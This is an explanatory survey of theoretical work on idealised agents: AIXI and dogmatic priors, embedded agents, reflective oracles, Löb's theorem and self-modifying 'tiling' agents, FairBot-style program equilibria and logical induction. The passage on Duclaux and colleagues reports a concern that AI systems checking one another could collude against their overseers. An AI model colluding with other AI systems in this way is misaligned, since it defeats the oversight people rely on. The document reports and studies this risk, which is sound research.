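No computer can carry out AIXI's full calculation, because some programs run for ever without printing anything and no general method can recognise them all. Hutter called this the model's major drawback from the start. *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* (Hutter, 2000) described a version that outperforms any other agent limited to time t and space l. Its running time is of the order t · 2^l, which is about 10^30 · t when l is 100. A later approximation, MC-AIXI-CTW,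 used models from data compression and a search method from computer Go. Hutter reported that it learned tic-tac-toe, Pac-Man and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without knowing the rules.

### A score for intelligence

In 2007 Shane Legg and Hutter used the same weights to define intelligence as an ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In the notation of Leike and Hutter, slightly simplified, the intelligence of a policy π is

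Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) · V(π, ν),

where the sum runs over all computable environments ν. K(ν) is the length of the shortest program for the environment, and V(π, ν) is the average reward the policy collects there, on a scale from 0 to 1.

An agent can earn at most 6 in the three-program world, so dividing the rewards by 6 puts them on that scale. A policy that always leaves the output off scores about 0.22, and one that always leaves it on scores about 0.17. AIXI scores 0.25, the highest possible, because its equation maximizes this same sum. Its top score therefore follows from the definition and is not independent evidence that either the agent or the measure captures intelligence.

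No policy can score 0 or 1 in the full version, because one environment always gives the maximum reward and another always gives none, whatever the agent does. Computable policies can score arbitrarily close to AIXI. For example, a policy could store AIXI's first few thousand moves in a table and take any actions afterwards. If distant rewards count for little, it would score almost as high as AIXI.

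### Priors that keep AIXI ignorant

In any computable environment, AIXI's estimate of the reward its own policy will bring converges to the truth as it follows that policy. This guarantee does not cover the actions it avoids, because an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes, whereas a predictor sees the next symbol regardless of what it predicted. Laurent Orseau showed in 2010 that AIXI therefore fails to approach the best possible performance in some computable environments.

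Leike and Hutter made the problem much worse. They start with any computable policy, such as leaving the output off for ever, and define an environment ν that punishes departures from it. While the agent follows the policy, ν behaves exactly as AIXI's ordinary mixture of environments, ξ, predicts. After the first departure, ν pays nothing ever again. They then combine the two into a new mixture,

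ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ,

where ε is a small positive number. This *dogmatic prior* still gives every computable environment some weight, so it is a universal prior like Solomonoff's.

If ε is 0.1, ν starts with ten times the weight of ξ. The two make identical predictions as long as the agent follows the policy, so its observations can't change that ratio, and its probability for ν stays at 10/11. Departing from the policy is worth at most 1/11, or about 0.09, even if ξ predicts the maximum reward for it. AIXI therefore keeps to the policy whenever it expects more than 0.1 from doing so, and it never tries the heater or learns that the punishment isn't real.

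A dogmatic AIXI could follow a poor policy forever. In a task that gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit, for example, the policy might get only every third bit right. Its average reward would be 1/3 per bit, while random guessing would average 1/2.

Requiring a machine that is close to some ordinary reference machine may not exclude such priors. With ε at 0.1, a program for the ordinary machine needs only about 4 extra bits to run on the dogmatic one. A translator in the other direction must contain the policy, but the policy may also be short. Someone also still has to choose the reference machine. Markus Müller tried in 2010 to single out natural machines by how easily they simulate one another, but the distribution he was looking for does not exist.

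Leike and Hutter also constructed an *indifference prior* for agents with a finite lifetime. The universal machine reads the first bits of each program as a key that scrambles the agent's actions, one bit per step, and the prior weights all keys equally. Every action then has the same expected reward, so AIXI's behaviour depends only on how it breaks ties. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), adds a "Gödel prior" that stops the time-limited version of AIXI from acting at all.

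These constructions also undermine the 2007 measure. An AIXI built on one universal machine can score close to the minimum on another, and any computable policy, including doing nothing, scores close to the maximum on some machine. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence. They do not show that a sensible choice of machine leads to such behaviour, but there is no agreed way to tell which choices are sensible.

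BayesExp, an agent Tor Lattimore described in 2013, explores more than AIXI does. This lets it eventually perform as well as the best policy, on average over time, whichever universal machine it uses. But it has to explore even when it knows that doing so is likely to lose it a lot of reward. It can also meet this standard by entering a trap, a state in which its actions no longer make any difference and every policy is therefore optimal.

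### Worlds with another AIXI in them

AIXI's hypotheses are environments whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, with estimates that never decrease. AIXI's own choices are harder to compute than these probabilities, so a world that contains another AIXI is not among its hypotheses. When two AIXIs interact, realizability therefore fails for both, and neither is guaranteed to learn to predict what happens.

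*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but does not expect the game to simulate the player. AIXI assumes that nothing in the environment can alter its policy. A real machine, however, runs on hardware that obeys the same physics as everything around it, which causes many other problems for embedded agents.

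In 2012 Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring described a series of agents embedded to different degrees in the computation that produces their universe. In the most extreme case, the agent is a collection of bits on the tape of the machine that runs the environment, so the environment can alter it like any other bits. Wyeth and Hutter think this captures all the problems of embeddedness, but they doubt it makes a useful theory of intelligence because it assumes so little.

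Others kept more of AIXI and tried to enlarge its set of hypotheses. Game theorists had already met the difficulty in 1993, when Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who learn about one another over a repeated game. They proved that the players come to play approximately a *Nash equilibrium*, in which nobody can gain by changing strategy alone, if each player's beliefs contain a *grain of truth*. Roughly, this means that each player gives a positive probability to what the others are really doing.

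The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that also contains the best replies to beliefs about that class. As Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues explain in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), adding the missing strategies one at a time does not work. Suppose the first player's best reply is not among the strategies the second player considers. Adding it changes the second player's beliefs, which may change that player's best reply to one the first player does not consider. A class containing only the strategies of one Nash equilibrium contains the best replies it needs, but players with such beliefs have nothing to learn. For two decades, most results on richer classes were impossibility proofs.

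### Oracles that answer at random

Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced *reflective oracles* in 2015. In the theory of computation, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions a program could not settle alone. Given a program, an input and a number p, a reflective oracle answers yes if the program outputs 1 on that input with a probability greater than p, and no if the probability is smaller. If the probability equals p, the oracle may answer at random. The program may use the same oracle.

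The oracle avoids a paradox because it can sometimes answer at random. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Always answering yes would make the program always output 0, and always answering no would make it always output 1, so either answer would be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and the oracle is allowed to answer at random in that case. If the threshold is 0.3 instead of 1/2, the oracle must answer yes with probability 0.7.

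The same mechanism produces sensible play in games. In matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails, and the first wins if the coins match and the second wins if they differ. Suppose each player asks the oracle whether the other is more likely to show heads, and chooses a side accordingly. If the second player leaned towards heads, the first would always show heads, so the second would always show tails, which contradicts the assumption. Assuming that the second player leaned towards tails leads to a similar contradiction. The only consistent solution is for both to show heads half the time, which is the game's Nash equilibrium.

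A program can also find any other program's probabilities to any desired precision by querying the oracle with different values of p. (If the other program might run forever without output, the oracle may assign the missing probability to 0 or 1 arbitrarily.) This makes it possible to define a reflective AIXI, whose hypotheses are programs with access to the oracle. The agent is itself such a program, so its hypotheses include worlds containing other agents of its kind. An agent that relies on proofs about its own reasoning, rather than on probabilities, faces another obstacle, Löb's theorem.

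Jan Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein used this approach in 2016 to give the first solution for a rich class of strategies, but they concentrated on players who do not know the rules of the game. Their players use Thompson sampling: they draw one hypothesis at random from their current beliefs, act for a while as if it were true, and then draw again. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues solved Kalai and Lehrer's original problem in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025). Their class contains every computable strategy and the best replies to reasonable beliefs about the class. Bayesian players with such beliefs come arbitrarily close to a Nash equilibrium in a known repeated game, and so do players who use Thompson sampling when the game is unknown.

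Some reflective oracles are *limit-computable*, which means that a program can approximate them ever more closely, but there is no general way to tell how close it has come. The agents built on them are also limit-computable, whereas AIXI with an infinite lifetime is limit-computable only if it may choose actions within some fixed margin of the best. Wyeth and Hutter therefore regard reflective AIXI as a better starting point than AIXI for practical approximations, as well as an excellent approach to embeddedness. In their view, its main limitation is that it still assumes unlimited computing power. That makes it unclear what the model implies about an agent that improves itself by becoming faster or more efficient.

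### Self-AIXI

AIXI plans through its whole future, which takes an enormous search. In 2023 Elliot Catt and colleagues introduced Self-AIXI, which searches only over its next action. It keeps hypotheses about its own policy as well as its environment, and learns from its past actions how it tends to act. It chooses the action with the highest estimated total reward, assuming that it will then act as it predicts.

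The agent's predictions may be poor at first. Once it has learned to predict its own one-step improvements, adding another amounts to planning two steps ahead. It then learns to predict this two-step planning as well. Catt and colleagues proved that under certain assumptions this process leads to the same behaviour as AIXI's full planning.

One assumption was that the agent's hypotheses about itself include its actual policy, but Catt and colleagues did not show how to ensure this. Both Wyeth and colleagues and Meulemans and colleagues solved that problem in 2025 with reflective oracles. Another assumption, the "sensibly off-policy" condition, limits how much worse a guide the agent's self-prediction may become after an action it would not normally take. Catt and colleagues conjectured that this condition holds for all reasonable sets of hypotheses. Meulemans and colleagues disproved the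 conjecture using a prior related to the dogmatic prior. For any fixed number of planning steps, they found a universal machine and a computable environment for which the agent never learns to act as well as full planning would, even though the truth is among its hypotheses.

### Joint AIXI and the environment that copies

Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the environment. A more direct way to make AIXI part of its world is to apply Solomonoff's predictor to the entire history of actions and percepts, a₁e₁a₂e₂…, where the percept eₜ consists of the observation and reward at step t. Researchers had usually assumed that this would fail, but Wyeth and Hutter, who named the resulting agent *joint AIXI*, found little detailed analysis of it.

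Joint AIXI predicts each percept from the history and its latest action, and chooses the best plan according to those predictions. Its own actions therefore count as evidence. When the agent switches on, a hypothesis that predicted this action gains weight, and that hypothesis may also imply something about the room. In ordinary AIXI, only the percepts affect the weights, because the actions are inputs that the hypotheses do not predict.

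The agent's choices are again harder to compute than anything in its hypotheses, so there is no useful guarantee about which actions will occur. Wyeth and Hutter therefore considered the worst case, in which an adversary chooses the actions. They tested the predictor on perhaps the simplest environment that responds to an agent. The actions are 0 and 1, and each percept copies the action before it, so the actions 0, 1, 1 produce the percepts 0, 1, 1.

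They used a 2011 theorem by Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane to show that joint AIXI's predictor can fail to learn this. For some infinite sequence of actions, the probability it gives to the correct copy does not settle at 1, and the probability it gives to the whole sequence of actual percepts shrinks towards zero as the sequence grows. AIXI's predictor cannot fail like this, because the copying environment is one of its hypotheses. If that hypothesis starts with a weight of 1/1000, the probability AIXI gives to the correct percept sequence never falls below 1/1000, whatever the actions.

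*Normalising* the predictor removes this failure. Solomonoff's probabilities for the next symbol can add up to less than 1, because some programs stop or run on without printing anything more. Normalisation divides each symbol's probability by the total for all symbols. Suppose the predictor gives 0.60 to the correct copy, 0.01 to the wrong symbol and 0.39 to the possibility that no symbol follows. After normalisation the correct copy has 0.60/0.61, or about 0.98. Wyeth and Hutter showed that the normalised predictor eventually learns any deterministic environment that keeps producing percepts, even if an adversary chooses the actions. It follows that in the copying example the unnormalised predictor assigns the probability missing from the correct symbol to the possibility that the sequence ends, rather than continuing to expect the wrong symbol.

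The positive result probably does not extend to environments that involve chance, though Wyeth and Hutter leave the question open. They would also need to show that joint AIXI learns quickly in all the environments AIXI can handle. The negative result is also incomplete, because joint AIXI may never choose the actions that an adversary would. Nobody knows whether it would behave well in reasonable environments when it chooses its own actions.

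### Agents that predict themselves and one another

In November 2025 Meulemans and colleagues, most of them at Google, combined joint prediction with a set of hypotheses that includes the agent. Each hypothesis, which they call a *universe*, is a program that generates both the agent's actions and its percepts. After each action and each percept, the agent updates the probabilities of the universes by Bayes's rule. In the basic version it then chooses the plan with the highest expected reward, treating each action as evidence about which universe it is in.

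This matters when other agents resemble it. In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose two players each earn 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector earns 3 and a lone cooperator 0. Defecting earns 1 more whatever the other player does. But suppose the agent gives a probability of 0.8 to universes in which the other player runs the same program and will make the same choice. In the remaining universes, the other player cooperates half the time, whatever the agent does. If the agent's choice does not make either kind of universe more likely, cooperating has an expected reward of 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.8 and defecting has 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.2, so the agent cooperates.

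This is *evidential* decision theory, which judges an action by what the agent would expect to happen if it learned that it had taken that action. *Causal* decision theory counts only the action's effects, and recommends defecting here. Meulemans and colleagues argue that evidential reasoning suits an agent whose deliberation is itself an event in the universe it is modelling. Critics of evidential decision theory would still object that a choice can be evidence of something without influencing it, even when the agent is part of that universe.

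Solomonoff's weights favour universes in which agents resemble one another. If a policy takes 1,000 bits to describe and the environment contains another agent with the same policy, a program for the whole universe needs to contain those 1,000 bits only once. That program is much shorter than separate programs for the agent and the environment combined, so it gets a much higher weight than if the two were independent. Meulemans and colleagues proved that some dependence of this kind exists for every universal machine and can be arbitrarily strong. Their proof uses specially built examples, so it does not show how strong the dependence would be between agents likely to be met in practice.

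To ensure that the agents' hypotheses include their own universes, they adapted reflective oracles and also constructed an alternative, the *reflective universal inductor*. This is a Solomonoff-style mixture of programs that can query an oracle about the mixture's own predictions. They proved that such a mixture exists for any suitable prior, though it may not be unique. Unlike a reflective oracle, it does not assign to 0 or 1 the probability left over from programs that never finish. However, all agents that use it must share the same prior, and each can make only a limited number of queries per action, so they cannot plan exactly over an infinite future, though they can look further ahead and calculate more accurately over time.

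When each agent's hypotheses include the true one, its predictions of its own actions and of everything it observes converge to the correct probabilities. The agents then approach what Meulemans and colleagues call a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, in which each agent does nearly the best it can according to its own beliefs and almost never observes anything that contradicts them. In such an equilibrium, copies of an agent can cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, which the usual Nash equilibrium of that game excludes.

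The guarantee is limited because the agent can still have wrong beliefs about actions it never takes. Meulemans and colleagues prove that for any deterministic policy and environment, some dogmatic beliefs make that policy the agent's best response. Embedding may make this problem worse. An ordinary AIXI may believe that a certain action leads to punishment, while an embedded agent may also believe that taking the action would be evidence that it lives in a bad universe. Either agent would avoid the action and so never learn that it was wrong. Random exploration could correct the belief, but it could also damage or disable the agent.

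Meulemans and colleagues liken their agents to those built on language models, which also predict actions and observations as parts of one sequence. But language models learn by gradually adjusting a network to batches of training data, and whether such training can approximate Bayesian prediction over all universes is an open problem. A practical approximation would probably lose the grain of truth, and nobody knows how quickly the benefits would disappear as a result. The theory also doesn't explain how an agent could safely rewrite its own goals or decision procedure. To predict one another, the agents must all consult the same external oracle, whose answers are already consistent before the agents meet.

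## Agents that reason about their own reasoning, from 2012

Reflective oracles let agents predict one another, but no computer can produce the oracle's answers exactly. A real agent has to reason about other agents and its own future self using only the proofs and calculations it can carry out.

In their 2014 agenda, Soares and Fallenstein divided the design of highly reliable agents into four topics. An agent needs ways to model a world that contains it, to make choices, to reason about mathematical facts it hasn't had time to work out, and to reason about agents more intelligent than itself. They called the last of these *Vingean reflection* after Vernor Vinge, who had stressed how hard it is for people to predict such agents. People may build a moderately intelligent system that then improves itself, and the outcome would then depend on whether the first system judged its improvements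 correctly. Soares and Fallenstein thought that existing methods could verify that a military drone obeys its rules of engagement, but that verifying an artificial general running a whole war would be a different problem. A system that could work out all its successor's moves in advance would already be as clever as the successor, so a system that builds a smarter one has to trust it on more abstract grounds.

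Engineers use formal logic when they need very high reliability, as with autopilot software. Soares and Fallenstein expected that a careful AI might do the same before changing itself. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff had already studied agents of this kind and found that Löb's theorem, published in 1955, was an obstacle. They refined their results at MIRI workshops in November 2012 and April 2013.

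### Löb's theorem

*Peano arithmetic*, or PA, is a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Logicians can give every formula and every proof a code number, so some statements about numbers are also statements about proofs. Write PA ⊢ φ if PA has a proof of the sentence φ, and □φ for the sentence of arithmetic that expresses this fact inside PA. The logician Martin Löb proved that

if PA ⊢ (□φ → φ), then PA ⊢ φ.

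PA can prove "if φ has a proof in PA, then φ is true" only when it can prove φ itself. This is surprising because mathematicians believe that everything PA proves is true, so one might expect PA to prove the implication for every φ.

Löb's proof uses a self-referential sentence ψ that is equivalent to "if ψ has a proof, then φ". If PA proves ψ, it can verify that proof, so it also proves □ψ, and the two together give φ. PA can formalize this argument, so PA ⊢ (□ψ → □φ). If PA also proves □φ → φ, then PA ⊢ (□ψ → φ). This is equivalent to ψ, so PA proves ψ. It can verify this proof too, so it proves □ψ and therefore φ.

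If φ is a false sentence such as 0 = 1, the implication □φ → φ means that PA is consistent. Löb's theorem then becomes Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which states that PA cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent.

### Why a cautious controller cannot approve its replacement

Suppose a controller has to keep the pipes from freezing and acts only on proofs. Write G for "the pipes never freeze". The controller takes an action a only after finding a proof in PA of a → G. A newer controller follows the same rule but has a faster chip, so it will find proofs that the old one would never reach. The old controller has to decide whether to hand over the heating:

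1. It can read the new controller's program. From this it proves that if the new controller takes some action b, then PA has a proof of b → G. In symbols, b implies □(b → G).
2. To approve the handover, it must prove that the pipes will be safe whatever the new controller does. It therefore needs to get from □(b → G) to b → G.
3. That step has the form □φ → φ. By Löb's theorem, PA proves it only if PA already proves b → G.

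So the old controller can approve only actions whose safety it could prove directly, which means doing the new controller's reasoning in advance. Harmful actions are also a problem. If b means draining the boiler, PA has no proof of b → G, so the new controller will never do b, but the old controller cannot prove that it won't.

The old controller would have the same difficulty with an exact copy of itself, so the new chip's speed is irrelevant. It would also have the difficulty with its own later self, since staying in charge until tomorrow is a way of choosing tomorrow's controller. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff named this difficulty the *Löbian obstacle*. Adding an axiom that whatever the controller's system proves is true, including what it proves using the new axiom, would make things worse. By Löb's theorem, the enlarged system would prove every sentence, including 0 = 1, and the controller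 would approve any action.

### Tiling agents and their costs

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* (2013), Yudkowsky announced a draft paper on agents that approve the construction of highly similar agents. He and Herreshoff called them *tiling* agents because the design repeats from one generation to the next.

The simplest way round the obstacle is to give each controller a stronger proof system than its successor. Let PA+1 be PA with the added axiom that everything PA proves is true, let PA+2 be PA+1 with the added axiom that everything PA+1 proves is true, and so on. A controller that uses PA+100 can approve a successor that uses PA+99. After 100 handovers, though, the controller running the heating uses plain PA and cannot approve a successor. Each successor can also prove a little less than the controller it replaces, even though the handovers are meant to produce better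 controllers.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also found two constructions in which the chain of agents never ends and no agent's power to prove things falls below a level fixed at the start. Roughly, the countdown starts from the code number of the first contradiction in set theory instead of from 100. If set theory is consistent, this number doesn't exist and the countdown never reaches zero. But the agents cannot prove that it doesn't exist, and this keeps their systems consistent. The drawback is that a controller's reason for trusting its replacement now involves a fact about set theory that is unrelated to the pipes it controls.

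In *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), the mathematician Nik Weaver found the constructions clever but thought they had "a nonstandard flavor". He suggested letting the second agent think but not act. It would search for proofs and report which actions it considers safe, while the first agent kept control of the switch. For a machine that modifies itself, this could mean restricting which parts of its source code it may rewrite. The first agent then only has to accept the second's judgement on particular actions, and need not affirm in advance that all the second's judgements will be correct.

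An agent can trust its future self too easily. Suppose the controller has to bleed the radiators at some point and is confident that its later self will do it. It can put the job off today, and its later self can reason the same way tomorrow, so the job never gets done. Demski and Garrabrant, in *Embedded Agency* (2019), describe this *procrastination paradox* as the opposite failure to the Löbian obstacle. They write that agents that trust their future selves without a reason tend to be consistent but unreliable. They add that existing results cover only limited decision procedures, such as aiming for an acceptable outcome rather than the best one.

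The obstacle also arises outside arithmetic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) points out that Löb's theorem needs only three rules and the ability to form self-referential sentences. Applied to knowledge, the rules are that an agent knows whatever its logic proves, knows the consequences of what it knows, and, when it knows something, knows that it knows it. Common logics of knowledge and belief in game theory, computer science and philosophy include these rules, and become inconsistent once agents can form the relevant sentences about their own reasoning. The paper proposes two logics that avoid this inconsistency while keeping a plausible account of human-like knowledge and belief.

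### Programs that cooperate because of Löb's theorem

The same theorem can help two agents trust each other. Suppose each player in the previous section's prisoner's dilemma submits a program that can read the other program's source code before it chooses. If neither player can gain by submitting a different program, the two programs form a *program equilibrium*, a term the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced in 2004.

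One such program, CliqueBot, cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. Two CliqueBots cooperate and earn 2 each. If one player switches to any other program, CliqueBot defects and that player earns at most 1. But CliqueBot also defects against a copy of itself that has an added comment or has been translated into another programming language.

Six researchers, including Mihály Bárász, Christiano and Yudkowsky, proposed a better program, FairBot, in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014). FairBot cooperates if PA proves that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. It isn't obvious what two FairBots will do, because each one's choice depends on what can be proved about the other's. Mutual defection looks just as consistent as mutual cooperation.

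Write A for "the first FairBot cooperates" and B for "the second FairBot cooperates". From the two programs, PA can prove □B → A and □A → B. Now suppose PA had a proof of "A and B". It would then have a proof of A and a proof of B, each program would find the proof it was looking for, and both would cooperate. PA can follow this argument, so it proves

□(A and B) → (A and B).

This has the form that Löb's theorem requires, so PA proves "A and B". Both programs find the proof and cooperate. The argument doesn't require the two programs to be identical, so FairBots also cooperate when they are written in different programming languages or use different proof systems.

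FairBot is also safe from exploitation as long as PA proves only true statements about what the programs do, because it cooperates only when it has a proof that its opponent will too. It also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everybody, when it could have earned 3 by defecting, which may be a weakness. The same paper describes PrudentBot, which cooperates with itself and with FairBot but defects against unconditional cooperators. To do so, it has to check that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. If the opponent is FairBot, this means proving that a search in PA will fail, which PA cannot do without proving its own consistency, so PrudentBot makes that check in PA+1.

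### Proofs of limited length

The original FairBot may search forever. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), Andrew Critch studied FairBot_k, which considers only proofs of at most k symbols and defects if it finds none. He proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length and used it to show that two copies of FairBot_k cooperate once k is large enough. This may be surprising, because a proof about a proof about a proof might seem to need more symbols than any limit allows.

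Nobody knows how large that is. Levine lists the question as an open problem: given a proof of □φ → φ with k symbols, how many symbols might the shortest proof of φ need? A modest bound with explicit constants would let researchers calculate how much computing the programs need before they can cooperate. He also lists the smaller task of running the search in a weak proof system and tabulating the smallest k at which two given programs cooperate.

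Programs can cooperate without Löb's theorem by simulating each other. Each program cooperates outright with probability 0.1, and otherwise runs the other program and copies what it does. Each run may start another, but the chain takes ten steps on average to reach a program that cooperates outright, and every earlier program then copies that choice. Levine reports that proponents of this approach consider it more robust than using proofs.

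### The machine-checked version

Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, formalized the bounded theory in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. AI agents built on Claude models wrote most of the about 159,000 lines over about two months. The formalization covers programs that search for proofs and programs that simulate. Every outcome the paper reports is either a theorem or is stated to depend on an open question.

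FairBot_k appears in their work as DupocBot, for "defect unless proof of cooperation". CupodBot instead cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. Even so, two CupodBots with long enough proof searches defect against each other. The Löbian argument applies with the two actions swapped. A proof that both defect would make both defect, so by Löb's theorem such a proof exists.

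Duclaux and colleagues used a symmetry to work out what happens when DupocBot meets CupodBot, which had been an open problem since 2022. In their proof system "cooperate" and "defect" play the same role, so swapping them throughout a proof produces another valid proof of the same length. The swap also turns DupocBot into CupodBot. The two bots must therefore make opposite choices when they meet, which means one exploits the other. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects, however long or short the proof search.

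Other matches depend on how long a proof must be to show that a search has failed. For example, one program cooperates with everyone except CupodBot, and runs a proof search of length k to find out whether it is facing CupodBot. Against DupocBot this search fails, so the program cooperates. DupocBot cooperates in return only if it can prove, in at most k symbols, that the search fails. Whether it can is tied to an open problem about the length of the shortest proof that the proof system has no contradiction of length k. Duclaux and colleagues therefore calculated their results under both possible answers.

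Eight programs also competed in simulated populations, where each program's share grew when it earned more than the average. Every population ended up fully cooperative if such failure proofs were too long to find, and 95.9% did if the proofs were short enough. DupocBot made up at least one ninth of the population in every fully cooperative equilibrium. In further experiments, programs received only partial information about their opponents, and more information generally led to more cooperation.

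Duclaux and colleagues see this partly as a warning. Some safety methods rely on AI systems to check or argue against one another, but systems that know a lot about one another might instead cooperate against their overseers. The experiments support this concern for small programs in one game. It applies to present-day language models only by analogy, because they don't search for proofs about each other's weights.

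### Probabilities for sentences nobody has proved

FairBot either finds a proof that the other program will cooperate or it doesn't. An agent that has to act before the search finishes needs to estimate how likely cooperation is from the calculations it has done so far. Ordinary probability theory doesn't help much with this. Soares and Fallenstein imagine a box containing a complicated Rube Goldberg machine that drops a ball into one of two chutes. Probability theory can represent uncertainty about which machine is in the box, but it assumes that an agent who knows exactly how the machine is built also knows which chute the ball will fall into.

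The same assumption undermines the standard way of assigning probabilities to mathematical sentences, which requires the probabilities to respect all logical relations. Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues point out in *Inductive Coherence* (2016) that such probabilities equal 1 for everything PA can prove, including the output of any program that finishes. An agent with these probabilities could never be unsure about the result of a long calculation.

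Dutch book arguments, like the one about the apples, have a related problem because they assume that the bookmaker knows no more than the agent. If the bookmaker has already calculated a digit of π that the agent has not, the agent can lose money without being irrational. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) therefore requires only that nobody can exploit the agent forever using a method that is easy to compute.

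They describe the agent's beliefs as prices in a market. A share of a sentence φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false. The agent's probability for φ on day n is its price Pₙ(φ), at which it will buy or sell. Meanwhile a slow *deductive process* publishes more and more theorems. A *trader* is a program that decides each day how many shares to buy or sell, in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the day's number. If it buys sᵢ(φ) shares of φ on day i (a negative number if it sells), its gain by day n is

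Σ(i ≤ n) Σ(φ) sᵢ(φ) · [W(φ) − Pᵢ(φ)],

where W(φ) is 1 if φ is true and 0 if it is false. Nobody may know yet which it is, so the calculation covers every assignment W of truth values that basic logic and the theorems published so far still allow. The trader *exploits* the market if, over all days and all these assignments, its possible losses have a limit but its possible gains do not. A market that no such trader can exploit is a *logical inductor*.

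### A digit of π

Let φₙ be the sentence "the digit of π at place 2ⁿ is a 7". On day 40 the market must price a claim about roughly the trillionth digit, long before the deductive process reaches it. Suppose the market prices each sentence at 0.30 on its day. A trader can sell shares at 30 cents and never hold more than ten unsettled sales at once, so it can lose at most 10 × $0.70 = $7 on them. If about one digit in ten is a 7, then after 1,000 settled sales the trader has taken in $300 and paid out about $100. Its profit keeps growing without limit while its losses stay bounded. No trader can exploit a logical inductor this way, so the inductor's prices for such sentences must settle near 0.10, unless some trader can find a pattern in the digits.

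Suppose the deductive process eventually proves φ₄₀. If the price then stayed at 0.60, a trader could buy a share every day and make a guaranteed profit of 40 cents on each. The price must therefore approach 1.

A market that paid out only when someone proved a sentence would price the sentence at its chance of being proved, as *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains. A logical inductor also prices sentences that nobody can ever prove or refute. Suppose φ is one of these and the prices of φ and "not φ" add up to 0.90. A trader can buy one share of each for a total of 90 cents, and the pair is worth $1 because one of them must be true. The trader can repeat this every day, so the sum of the two prices must approach 1.

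### What logical inductors achieve

Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and their colleagues gave an algorithm that satisfies the criterion. Each day it pools the trades of a growing list of traders with limited budgets, then finds prices at which the pool can gain almost nothing whatever turns out to be true. Such prices exist because the traders' orders must change gradually as prices change, so between a price at which the pool wants to buy and one at which it wants to sell there is a point where it wants neither. They proved, among other things, that:

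- The price of every sentence settles down over time, and the final prices obey the laws of probability. If φ implies ψ, for example, ψ ends up with at least as high a price as φ.
- Given an easily generated series of theorems, the market learns to price each one near 1 by the time it comes up, even if its proof takes far longer to find.
- A sentence that PA can neither prove nor refute ends with a price strictly between 0 and 1.
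- In the limit, the prices are at least as good a guide to sequences of observations as Solomonoff's predictor, up to a constant factor, and in some cases far better.
- The market develops accurate beliefs about its own prices, and learns to trust its future beliefs more than its present ones. If it supposes that its price for φ next year will be at least 0.8, its price for φ on that supposition should now be about 0.8 or more.

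The last result is the kind of self-trust that Löb's theorem rules out for a proof-based agent. The logical inductor can have it because its trust is approximate and allows for error. Soares and Fallenstein had warned in 2014 that many of the Gödelian obstacles carried over to early probabilistic logics, so this was an advance on simply replacing proofs with probabilities.

However, the guarantees barely constrain the prices on any particular day. Someone could replace the prices of the first million days with arbitrary numbers, and the result would still be a logical inductor, because no trader can make an unlimited profit in a million days. The algorithm is also far too slow to run on interesting problems. Finally, a logical inductor only has beliefs, so it needs a decision procedure to be an agent, and the available ones do not fit it well.

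### Self-trust without proofs

Demski, Hsia and Rapoport returned to tiling in *Understanding Trust* (2025), using agents that maximize expected utility. They define an agent as trusting another agent, or its later self, if it would not prefer to modify that agent when given the chance. They hope eventually to apply such results to people deciding whether to trust an AI, and to AIs that must let people correct them.

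Their agents follow updateless decision theory, choosing the action they would have wanted to commit to before making their observations. In one version, the agent chooses a complete policy at the start. If only its outward behaviour affects the results, the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, because any behaviour a modification could produce was already available as a policy. Demski and colleagues consider this theorem unsatisfying, since the agent makes all its decisions at once and never has to trust a later self whose choices it cannot foresee.

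The other version chooses one action at a time, which is more realistic but can leave the agent's actions badly coordinated. Suppose the agent must press a red or a green button twice, with no memory of its first press but with a note of which press it is on. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it assigns a probability of 0.8 to pressing red on the other occasion, pressing red has an expected value of $4 and pressing green $2. The agent may therefore press red both times, and would benefit from rewiring itself to press green.

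Demski and colleagues proved that, without such coordination problems, this version doesn't prefer to modify itself either. Imagine a controller that could solder its circuits at noon to force the heater on at six. They compare this with merely pretending to solder:

1. Soldering is worth exactly as much as pretending to solder and then running the heater at six anyway.
2. That is worth no more than pretending and then taking the best available action at six.
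3. That in turn is worth no more than leaving the controller to choose at six by its usual rule.

So the controller gains nothing by soldering. It only needs to know the rule it will use at six, not the action it will choose. But the last step assumes that the controller's estimate for "whatever my rule picks" is at least as high as its estimate for the best specific action. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. The theorem also assumes that each modification changes only one later decision. They expect some limit of this kind to remain, because an agent that learns from experience never sees all the consequences of a permanent change to itself.

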